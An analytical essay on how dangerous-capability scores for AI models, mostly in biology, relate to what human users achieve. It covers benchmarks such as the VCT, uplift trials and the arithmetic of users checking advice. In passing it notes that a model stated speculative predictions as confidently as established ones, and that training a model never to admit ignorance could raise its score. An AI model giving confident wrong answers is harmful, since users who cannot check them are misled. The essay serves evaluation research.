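# What a dangerous capability score measures when the user must catch the model's mistakes

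## Why a model's score and a user's success can differ

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The companies that build the most capable models, government institutes and outside specialists run these tests before release. The result is usually a dangerous capability score, which in most cases comes from grading the model's answers. Someone who acted on those answers would also need to notice which were wrong, and not everyone can.

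In a harmless example, a householder asks a model how to fix a leaking washing machine and gets ten instructions, eight right and two wrong. A grader would give the list 80%, whoever uses it. The householder has never opened a washing machine, cannot tell which two are wrong, and follows all ten. One wrong instruction might waste ten minutes on a part that was never at fault, and the other might leave a hose loose and make the leak worse. A repair technician would cross out both and finish the job. A householder who distrusts everything the model writes would cross out some of the good instructions too, and might give up.

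Filtering means accepting the right suggestions and discarding the wrong ones. How well someone can do this depends on both the person and the task. The technician, for example, may be unable to filter tax advice. The 80% score does not measure this ability.

### Who runs the tests, and why so many concern biology

Testing for dangerous capabilities was still improvised in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early policy paper published that year, urged developers to look for these capabilities during and immediately after training. It said that evaluation at the time largely consisted of defining an unwanted behaviour and trying to elicit it from the model with bespoke methods.

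The methods have since become more standardised. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological evaluations into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically. In red-team exercises, people, often experts, try to get harmful help from a model. Controlled studies compare what people achieve with and without a model. The Forum's list of public evaluations from 2023 and 2024, which is not meant to be complete, has 18 entries. Twelve used benchmarks and six included a controlled study. The organisations listed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the British and American government institutes (which jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before release), and outside groups such as the research institute RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks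 and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) names twenty organisations, besides the leading developers, that do or fund work on AI and biosecurity.

Most leading developers publish their evaluation results in the report that accompanies a new model, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The November 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 is a recent example. One of OpenAI's own tests gave the model the background to 21 unpublished experimental results and had it estimate how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis, according to Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. Neither test had a human user. Outside evaluators often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time,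 according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

A practical reason for relying on scores is that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes. Companies therefore attach extra safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability they set in advance.

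Evaluations also exist for cyberattacks and for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers have studied the gap between a model's score and a user's success mostly in biology. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running experiments on people working with AI. Six of the 16 experiments they discussed concerned biology, the largest group.

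The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that companies could once cite biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts as evidence of low risk. They lost that evidence in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was much less clear what a high score showed. Laboratory work takes days or weeks and involves living material, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cautions that accuracy on written tasks may not predict how well the work goes from start to finish.

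### The chain from answer to outcome

Several steps lie between a model's answer and a harmful result. After the model answers a person's question, the person accepts the answer, rejects it, or keeps part of it. They then act, see what happens, and may return to the model with another question.

An output-graded test marks the model's answers alone, with no human user in the loop. A human-plus-model trial marks what people achieve with a model's help, usually against people without it. They cover different stretches of the chain:

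| Link | Output-graded test | Human-plus-model trial |
|---|---|---|
| The person asks | The test's writers supply the question | Participants put their own questions |
| The model answers | Graders mark this | The answer counts only through what participants do with it |
| The person accepts or rejects | Absent | Present, though often visible only in the final result |
| The person acts | Absent | Present if the task goes beyond writing an answer |
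| The person sees what happens | Absent | Present if the task gives feedback |

Who writes the questions can affect how well a benchmark score predicts a user's success. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions in many biology benchmarks, using technical terms, and that readers often take the scores as a forecast of what novices would get from the same model. Novices may not know those terms, just as a householder might type that there is water on the floor when a technician would ask about a part by name.

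Even for the one link that an output-graded test covers, the score needs careful interpretation. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), a biochemist's essay on AI evaluations, compares asking for the capital of Laos as an open question with asking for it as a multiple-choice question whose other options are London, Paris and Rome. The two questions give different kinds of evidence about someone's knowledge of geography. Likewise, finding errors planted in a published procedure doesn't show that a model can help a user whose experiment has failed.

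Many evaluations involve people, but mostly as judges. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers recruit people to rate how harmful a model's outputs are and seldom measure what those people could do with them. They add that red-teaming does have a person converse with the model, but ends once harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could have used it. Red-teamers are also often experts who can recognise a good answer, so we learn little from the exercise about users who can't. Zhang (2026), in a master's project titled *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes more generally that benchmarks, red-teaming and trials each rest on their own assumptions about who the user is, often unstated.

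A person can accept all the right advice and still fail to carry it out if they lack tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, use the term for skills ranging from muscle memory, such as a steady hand with an instrument, to the expert judgement needed to diagnose a failure that no manual covers. That judgement is much of what lets a user catch a wrong instruction, and a steady hand does not help with this. Novices can also do badly for reasons other than missing hand skills. After a 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had frequently given participants incorrect advice.

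Adding a user can change how two models compare, even on harmless questions. *ChatBench* (2025) compared the accuracy of models answering benchmark questions alone with the accuracy of people answering them with a model's help. On one free-text version of the model-only test, OpenAI's GPT-4o led a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, by 25 percentage points. The gap fell to 5 points in one of the set-ups with people. Users may have caught the weaker model's mistakes, or they may have failed to benefit from the stronger model's correct answers, and for a dangerous task it would matter greatly which explanation is right.

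### Uplift and the comparison group

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a person achieves, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose 60 of 100 householders repair their washing machines with a model's help. That figure alone doesn't measure uplift, because some of them would have managed with a manual and a search engine. If 55 of 100 similar people succeed with only those tools, the model has added 5 repairs, but if 10 do, it has added 50.

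The comparison group has to consist of similar people, which is why most trials assign participants at random. If participants chose for themselves, the keener or more technical ones might pick the model, which could make it look more helpful than it is. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) list what else a study must specify before its result can be interpreted: who the users are, what information they have without the model, which tasks count, how graders score them, and how large an effect must be to matter. They also separate help with making a plan from scratch from help with improving an existing plan. The second is closer to the technician's position, since the person already has a plan to check the model's answers against.

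Deciding what people "would otherwise have" gets harder every year. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) required its comparison group to use a search view without them. This keeps the summaries from helping the comparison group, but it also measures the model against a kind of search that is disappearing. A company deciding whether to release a new model may care more about what it adds to the models people already use.

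Vaccaro and colleagues propose expressing uplift as a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H the performance of people without it. They want every study to include a third condition as well, the standalone model, which does the task by itself. With that figure, AI, one can calculate whether the combination beats the better of its two parts:

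$$S = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\max(\text{H}, \text{AI})}$$

An example with invented numbers shows why the third condition is needed. Suppose that on a written quiz about appliance repair, householders with a search engine average 40%, householders with a model average 60%, and the standalone model scores 80%. Then U is 1.5 and S is 0.75. The model helped the householders, but they missed much of what it could have contributed. They may have rejected right answers or never asked the questions that would have produced them. An output-graded test would have given only the model's 80% score.

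Because U is a ratio, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 4% gives a U of 4, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives only 2, although the second change affects far more people. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made someone newly capable of the task. I would not rely on that sign in a small study, and regulators should not either.

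Zhang and colleagues mention earlier trials with only 8 to 10 participants. If one person in ten could do a task unaided, a comparison group of ten would have no successes about a third of the time.

AI developers and evaluators use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it much as the institute does but without defining a method, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next, with no people involved. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because some trials find that AI does not improve performance at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study,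 concludes that uplift is too loosely defined to measure easily. A claim that a model "provides uplift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the people were and what they had to work with without the model.

### Too high for some users, too low for others

A score that grades the model's outputs may overstate the risk from a user who cannot spot its mistakes, because eight correct instructions are less useful to someone who will also follow two wrong ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong or incomplete reply, or to know what to ask next, while experts can judge the model's suggestions and use the good ones in their existing work.

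The same score may understate the risk from a user who filters well. The technician drops the two bad lines, fills the gap from experience, and ends up with a better repair plan than the model wrote. The score might also understate the risk from people with less training if they interact with models at length. Most biology benchmarks record a single reply to a single prompt, but a person can spend hours with several models, learning and revising. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that single-reply scores could overstate or understate the risk, and they ran their trial to find out which.

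Trials have a similar problem because they measure particular people at a particular moment. Specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, said that participants often use AI less than researchers expect, though some had seen participants neglect the ordinary internet instead. The METR researcher warns that a trial's result combines the model's best ability with the participants' ability to use it, and that many participants may be slow to learn. First-time users could therefore do much worse in a trial than they would after a year of practice.

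## How tests that grade only the model's answers produce a score

An output-graded test has no participants, so slow learners and first-time users cannot lower the score. Its designers mainly have to decide what form the model's answer must take and how much credit a partly right answer earns. In most biology tests, the model picks one option from a list, selects every correct statement, writes a short answer, or completes a long task that graders mark against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. Each format involves an assumption about the person who would use the answer, though test designers rarely state it.

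### From one option to a whole plan

LAB-Bench is a 2024 multiple-choice test of biology research tasks, including finding facts in papers, reading figures, searching databases, working with DNA sequences and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) explain in *LABBench2* that the original used multiple choice to make grading easier. A simple program can mark the answers, but a model that guesses among four options scores 25% on average, and one that can rule out two and guesses between the others scores 50%.

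LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, mostly removes the answer options and makes the tasks more realistic. For instance, it supplies a whole paper where LAB-Bench supplied a single figure. Models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. Removing the options probably explains only part of that drop, because the tasks also became harder in other ways.

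The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has the model choose every correct statement from a list. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists, averaging nearly six years of research experience, contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322, about two-thirds of them with an image. It also left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous, so the VCT covers standard methods that laboratories use every day.

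Removing the searchable questions leaves those on which a non-expert would have the most trouble telling a right answer from a wrong one. A high VCT score therefore means that the model gave good advice that a novice could not easily recognise as good.

Each VCT question has four to ten statements, and the usual rule for scoring them is exact match. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a new open model called Beam, uses this rule. In symbols,

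$$\text{score} = \frac{\#\{q : M_q = C_q\}}{N}$$

where N is the number of questions, $C_q$ is the set of correct statements for question q, and $M_q$ is the set that the model selected. The top of the fraction counts the questions on which the two sets are identical. A model that finds three of four correct statements gets nothing, and so does one that finds all four and adds a wrong one.

A model gets credit for a question only if it judges every statement correctly, so guessing rarely works. Random selection succeeds about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Partial knowledge also earns a low score. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it scores 53% on questions with six statements and 35% on questions with ten. Virologists averaged 22.1% on the VCT. If every question had six statements and their mistakes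 were independent, that would mean they judged about 78% of the individual statements correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also used a second measure, edit distance, which gives credit for partly right answers. It counts how many statements one would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. Missing one right statement gives a distance of 1, and so does including one wrong statement. Neither exact match nor edit distance distinguishes these two mistakes, though for the householder with the washing machine, the first might leave the repair unfinished and the second might flood the kitchen.

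Short answers need a more capable grader. In World-Class Biology, a test of advanced research problems, each question comes with a reference explanation and an expert-written rubric that lists the required content and the relevant scientific errors. Reflection AI had three AI models compare each answer with both and took the majority verdict. With the rubric, the models can catch plausible errors that keyword matching would miss. The verdict is still only right or wrong, so it doesn't show how much of a wrong answer someone could have used.

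Long tasks come closest to what a person planning something would want from a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one in which the model had to write a complete virology laboratory protocol. Graders scored the protocol against a 96-point rubric that also listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole plan fail. In five runs the model worked as an agent, using tools over many steps and checking results as it went. The resulting protocols had three to five critical failures each, with an average of four.

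A protocol could earn most of the 96 points and still fail because of a single error, since a plan works only if every essential part of it does. In the same report, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1 on two other long virology tasks. Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 on these tasks as notable. These results don't contradict the protocol result, because the tasks differ. But someone who saw only the 0.94 might imagine a plan that nearly works rather than one with four fatal errors.

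### What the experts did

Test designers collect an expert baseline, the result that qualified people get on the same questions, because a score of 44% is hard to interpret without knowing that specialists score half as much. SecureBio gave each virologist a selection of VCT questions matched to their stated areas of expertise. Zhang and colleagues add that the experts had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

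Experts in the baseline are handicapped because they can't consult colleagues. SecureBio describes laboratory researchers taking a failed experiment to several colleagues in turn, and the answer key is itself a consensus among a few virologists. The baseline thus compares one specialist, working alone for half an hour, with the agreed view of several. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contains so much of that consensus. It also found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key, and at this level it is hard to know which is wrong.

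A model that outscores most virologists on the VCT is better than they are at matching the answers specialists agreed on for written questions, but this doesn't show that it could do their jobs.

The baseline also gives some indirect evidence about how well experts filter out a model's mistakes. The experts saw a mixture of right and wrong statements in their own field, and they accepted all the right ones and none of the wrong ones on fewer than a quarter of the questions. The question writers presumably chose wrong statements that would tempt a reader, and a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an expert who uses a model catches every mistake.

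Baselines on different tests are not interchangeable either, because "better than experts" can mean better than their mean or their median score. According to Reflection AI, the reference figure for World-Class Biology is 14%, above the mean score of the biologists who took it. For a test of molecular biology, the reference figure is 33%, above the median score.

### The user behind the scoring rule

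Grading a single answer assumes a user who asks once and accepts whatever comes back, like the householder who follows all ten instructions. Exact match also assumes that one omission or one wrong addition is enough to spoil the result. Reflection AI ran every test three times and averaged the attempts, which makes the score more stable but keeps the same assumptions about the user. A model that answers a question correctly in one of three runs earns a third of a point, just as a user who picked one of those answers at random would be right a third of the time.

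Pass@k, a rule common in tests of programming, gives full credit if any of k attempts is right. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 0.2 and k = 5 this gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. A model that is right one time in five scores 20% on a single attempt and 67% on pass@5. Only a perfect checker, someone who can look at five different answers and always recognise the right one, would get the benefit of the extra 47 points. A user who picks one of the five at random is back at 20%. In practice evaluators do not know p, so they run n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

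$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include at least one correct answer.

How much a perfect checker gains also depends on whether the model fails the same questions every time. If a model always answers a fifth of the questions correctly and never the rest, its single-attempt score is again 20%, but its pass@5 is also 20%, because more attempts at the questions it fails never produce a right answer. Two models with the same single-attempt score can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to a user who checks well.

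Answer options rule out many wrong answers before the model responds. The test's writers have reduced all the possible explanations of a failed experiment to a short list that contains the correct one, but a person whose experiment has failed has no such list. Choose-all questions reveal less than single-choice questions because the model has to reject every wrong statement without knowing how many are right, but the options still include the correct statements.

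Developers may also test several versions of a model and report the best result. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested copies saved at different points in training, along with a version that had no safeguards, and reported the highest score on each automated test. This estimates the most the model can do, which makes sense for a company that does not want to underestimate it. The scores do not describe the model any particular user would have had, because the best scores on different tests can come from different versions. Luck also raises the reported score. If four equally good versions each have a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the best of the four will score about 55% on average.

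### Confident errors and admitted ignorance

Under exact match, a wrong answer, a refusal, a missing answer and "I don't know" all score zero, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by training it never to admit ignorance, which would make it more dangerous to rely on for a user who cannot check its answers. The householder might call a technician if told that the model isn't sure, but would remove the wrong part if confidently told to.

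Experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic found that it stated speculative predictions with the same confidence as established steps. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was still poorly calibrated about how novel an idea was and which technical details mattered (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

A test could penalize errors by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer, and −c for a wrong one. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds c/(1+c). With c = 1, the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, and with c = 3, only when it is more than 75% sure.

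It is less clear that a dangerous capability test should do this. A wrong suggestion wastes a few seconds of the technician's time but might leave the householder needing a new floor, so no single value of c suits both. Also, if confident errors cancel out good answers in the score, a model could get a reassuringly low score while being very useful to someone able to discard the errors.

Reporting right, wrong and withheld answers separately avoids having to choose a penalty for wrong answers. Reflection AI does part of this for World-Class Biology. Beam answered 37.9% of the questions correctly and refused 4.9%, which leaves about 57% that were wrong, incomplete or otherwise unusable. But a response counted as a refusal only if it expressed explicit unwillingness to answer, so any admissions of ignorance would be included in the 57%.

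### Scores since 2024

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT. In 2025, o3 beat 94% of the virologists and scored about twice the expert mean. Scores kept rising until the spring of 2026.

| Reported | Model | VCT score | Expert mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 22.1% | SecureBio |
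| 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 22.1% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | 22.1% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | 22.1% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | 22.1% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.2 (text-only questions, revised test) | 56.4% | 21.1% | Reflection AI |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because Reflection AI used a version of the test that came out in July 2026, and only the 107 questions that had no images. Even so, GLM-5.2, an open model, scored close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the public.

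Small differences between the top scores mean little. In September Anthropic reported that it had updated the software it uses to run the VCT. With the new software, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, putting Mythos 5 ahead. Anthropic does not regard these changes as meaningful differences in dangerous capability.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them or no longer helps answer the question it was built for. Models score near the maximum on parts of LAB-Bench, and they have overtaken the human scores on its questions about planning molecular cloning experiments. Anthropic's April report omitted the biological and chemical tests that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had saturated. The best VCT score is still 40 points below 100%, though the real ceiling is lower if some of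 the test's answer keys are wrong. The VCT stopped being useful in 2024 for checking whether models fall short of virologists.

New tests may restore some of that information for a while. Reviewers at MCNAIR who examined Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 encouraged the company to develop new evaluations with outside groups and to expand the evaluations that people carry out.

### What a planted error can show

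Harder questions would not show whether the right answers would help anyone. Batalis argued in November 2026 that readers of AI evaluations should ask what an evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports, as scientists do with experiments. In her example from biochemistry, treated cells that contain less of a protein may be making less of it or breaking it down faster, and measuring the amount doesn't show which. The same reasoning supports her warning that finding planted errors is not the same as helping with a failed experiment, though she accepts that the two abilities may overlap.

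The way LABBench2 constructs such questions supports her. Laurent and colleagues write that an expert takes a protocol and introduces an error that would unambiguously cause a bad result. The expert then describes a hypothetical failure, and the model has to find the error that explains it. The prompt includes an instruction to name only one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes.

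A real user's problem lacks most of these conveniences. The written protocol may be sound but carried out incorrectly, and a user who hasn't noticed the mistake won't mention it. The user would also have to choose among several suggestions, which the test's prompt tells the model not to give. VCT questions are closer to real troubleshooting because they come from the writers' own experiments, but an expert has still decided which details the model sees.

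Batalis does not conclude that the tests are bad. An evaluation can be informative about the conditions it covers, and no single one has to answer every question about risk. The tests are also practical. Reflection AI put 13 models through the same questions three times each and scored them by the same rule. Because the questions are fixed, researchers can also give them to novices and compare the results directly. Human trials are much slower, and participants in the protocol trial had 16 hours each. Anthropic ran its automated tests on several versions of Mythos Preview, but ran its trials and expert red-teaming on only one because they take longer.

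Low scores on these tests are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot find a planted error when given a clear description of the failure will probably do no better with a novice's vague account of a real failure, and developers have used low scores in this way to help rule out risk. This inference holds only if the score reflects what the model can do. Some models in Reflection AI's tests copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the marking program would have treated their selections as missing if the company had not removed the sign. Anthropic suspects that the automatic grader in one DNA-design test rejects some valid approaches and passes some designs that would not work, and it plans to retire the test.

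Low scores on tests of biological knowledge have become rare. On one test about laboratory work with human pathogens, a score of 31% is higher than the median expert's. The weakest of Reflection AI's 13 models scored 48.3%.

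## How a user's checking changes what the same score means

Even models that outscore experts give some wrong answers, and the effect on a user's plan depends on how many of those answers the user accepts. Diagnostic tests miss some illnesses and raise some false alarms, and the arithmetic doctors use to interpret them also works for a user checking a model's advice.

### The arithmetic of imperfect checking

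Let *p* be the chance that a piece of advice is right, *a* the chance that the user accepts it if it is right, and *b* the chance that the user accepts it if it is wrong. A perfect checker has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, while the householder who follows every instruction has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.

Suppose a model gives 100 pieces of repair advice, 70 right and 30 wrong. A weak checker, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, accepts 63 of the right pieces and 18 of the wrong ones, so 78% of the accepted advice is right. A strong checker, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, accepts the same 63 right pieces but only 3 wrong ones, and 95% of the accepted advice is right. In general, by Bayes' rule,

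$$\text{share of accepted advice that is right} = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for a program that keeps drawing answers from a model until an imperfect checker accepts one.

The formula is simpler in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

$$\text{odds after checking} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

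With p = 0.7, the model's odds of being right are 7 to 3. The weak checker multiplies them by 1.5, which gives 7 to 2, and the strong checker multiplies them by 9, which gives 21 to 1. Someone who rejects half of all advice at random has a = b = 0.5. The ratio is then 1, so the advice they accept is no more likely to be right than the model's advice overall.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, treats a as the hit rate and b as the false alarm rate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory separates the ability to tell right from wrong, d′, from the general tendency to accept or reject, c:

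$$d' = z(a)-z(b), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(a)+z(b)]$$

Here z converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. The weak checker has a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −0.8, which indicates a strong tendency to accept. The strong checker has a d′ of about 2.6 and no tendency toward accepting or rejecting.

### A five-step repair

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a washing machine repair has five steps and fails if any step is wrong. The householder asks the model how to do each step, repeating the question until an answer seems right. Each answer has the same chance p of being right, regardless of earlier answers. The chance of a correct repair is then the fraction of accepted answers that are right, raised to the fifth power.

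| Chance that advice is right | Accepts everything | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7 | 17% | 28% | 79% |
| p = 0.95 | 77% | 84% | 97% |

Trained people can do about as badly as the weak checker. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught only 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct outputs.

With the less accurate model, the strong checker finishes the repair more than four times as often as someone who accepts everything. With the more accurate one, the difference is only 20 percentage points, because there are few errors to catch. Checking also helps little when the model is very inaccurate. At p = 0.1, half of what the strong checker accepts is still wrong, and the repair succeeds 3% of the time.

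Checking skill therefore matters most when the model is neither very weak nor very strong, but the exact point depends on the length of the task. The gap between the strong checker and someone who accepts everything is widest when p is about 0.65 for five-step tasks and about 0.89 for twenty-step tasks.

Long tasks need very low error rates. As *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out, small improvements in accuracy on each step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish once its accuracy is already high. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives an approximation for the number of steps, n, that one can complete with probability q if each step has a small chance ε of going wrong:

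$$n \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\epsilon}$$

When errors are rare, checking divides ε by about a/b and so multiplies the feasible length by about the same factor. At p = 0.95, someone who accepts everything has an even chance of completing 13 or 14 steps in a row, while the strong checker has an even chance of completing about 119. Even if a model is good enough that checking is unimportant for a short repair, the user may still need to check well during a long one.

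### When the assumptions fail

Real repairs differ from this example in several ways. The next table keeps p at 0.7 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Accepts everything | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 28% | 79% |
| A third of the wrong advice never changes on asking again | 17% | 25% | 51% |
| The user can ask only once per step | 17% | 10% | 10% |
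| Only two of the five steps matter | 49% | 60% | 91% |
| The user later notices and fixes half of the remaining errors | 44% | 55% | 89% |

Models often repeat their errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first. Across nine models, the larger ones made errors that varied between attempts much less often, but they made self-consistent errors about as often as the smaller ones or slightly more often.

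Reasoning before answering seems to make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of a model whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Two wrong answers to the same question matched 19% to 77% of the time with reasoning on and 10% to 65% of the time with it off, depending on the benchmark and model size. The highest figures come from multiple-choice questions, where some wrong answers would match by chance. These were fairly small open models, so the rates may differ for the best current ones.

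Repeated errors hurt the strong checker most. In the table's second row, the model always gives the same wrong advice on a tenth of the steps and makes independent errors on the rest, with 70% of its advice still right overall. The strong checker's success rate falls from 79% to 51%, while the weak checker's barely changes. If every error repeated, extra attempts would add nothing, as with pass@k, and even a perfect checker would finish at most 17% of the time. A strong checker who keeps seeing the same bad instruction can still stop and call a technician, so failing to finish the repair doesn't necessarily mean flooding the kitchen.

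If the user can ask only once per step, both checkers do worse than someone who accepts everything, because they reject a tenth of the right advice and get nothing in its place. When users can ask again, they pay in time instead. Dorner and colleagues give the average number of requests per accepted answer as

$$\frac{1}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

For the five-step repair, this comes to about 6 requests for the weak checker and 8 for the strong one. A weak checker who became stricter without getting better at telling right from wrong might accept 50% of right advice and about 15% of wrong advice. This user would finish a little over half the time instead of 28%, but would need about 13 requests. The ratio a/b thus depends on patience as well as skill. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that in longer tasks, failed attempts can turn twenty operations into eighty.

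The same paper describes a run in which an AI agent took 98 actions, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the system. Treating all 98 as equally important would greatly overstate how easily such a task fails.

Other errors do more harm than the right answers do good. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a set of imperfect tests. They gave a point for a correct program and subtracted points for a faulty one that had passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero. Likewise, a householder might do better not to ask a model how to fix a washing machine if a flood would be far worse than leaving it broken.

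The last row of the table allows for errors that show up later, such as a leak in a test run. The user who accepts everything benefits most from this, since that user has the most errors left to find. But noticing an error doesn't guarantee fixing it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten software agents fixed only about half of the errors they detected in their own work.

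A more basic difficulty is that a and b may change with p. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), people searched images for a letter T while a simulated model drew a box around the shape it identified as one. When the box was around the wrong letter, people could see the mistake by looking inside it, but they overlooked more of these mistakes when the model was right on 95% of the images than when it was right on 50%.

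If people check less carefully as models improve, they lose some of the benefit. Suppose the strong checker in the repair example becomes a weak one when p rises from 0.7 to 0.95. Success then rises only from 79% to 84%. If p rises only to 0.75, success falls to 37%. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects. In their model, a better AI can lower the joint result if the worker overrates it and reduces their effort too much. This is a theoretical possibility, but in Matzen and colleagues' experiment people's overall accuracy still rose with the model's.

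Incentives may have the same effect. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that if an employer pays only for accurate results, keeping people checking becomes more expensive as the AI's errors become rarer. But according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people generally increase their reliance on automation as it becomes more reliable by less than the improvement warrants, so they may reject too much good advice from a very good model.

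### What a score and a trial leave unknown

A test that grades a model's outputs can at best estimate p, and it gives no information about a/b. A published score may not even estimate p well. Given how the VCT is built and scored, for example, a score of 57% doesn't mean that 57% of the advice a user received would be right. Putting such scores into the tables above would give meaningless results.

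A human-plus-model trial measures only the combined performance of the model and its users. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that a model's accuracy describes the model alone and a checker's acceptance rates describe the checker alone, while the improvement from checking depends on both.

Suppose a trial finds that 79% of householders complete the five-step repair with a model's help. The model might be right on 70% of steps, with participants who catch most of its mistakes, or it might be right on about 95.5% of steps, with participants who accept everything. If people who check nothing then used the model, 17% would succeed in the first case and 79% in the second.

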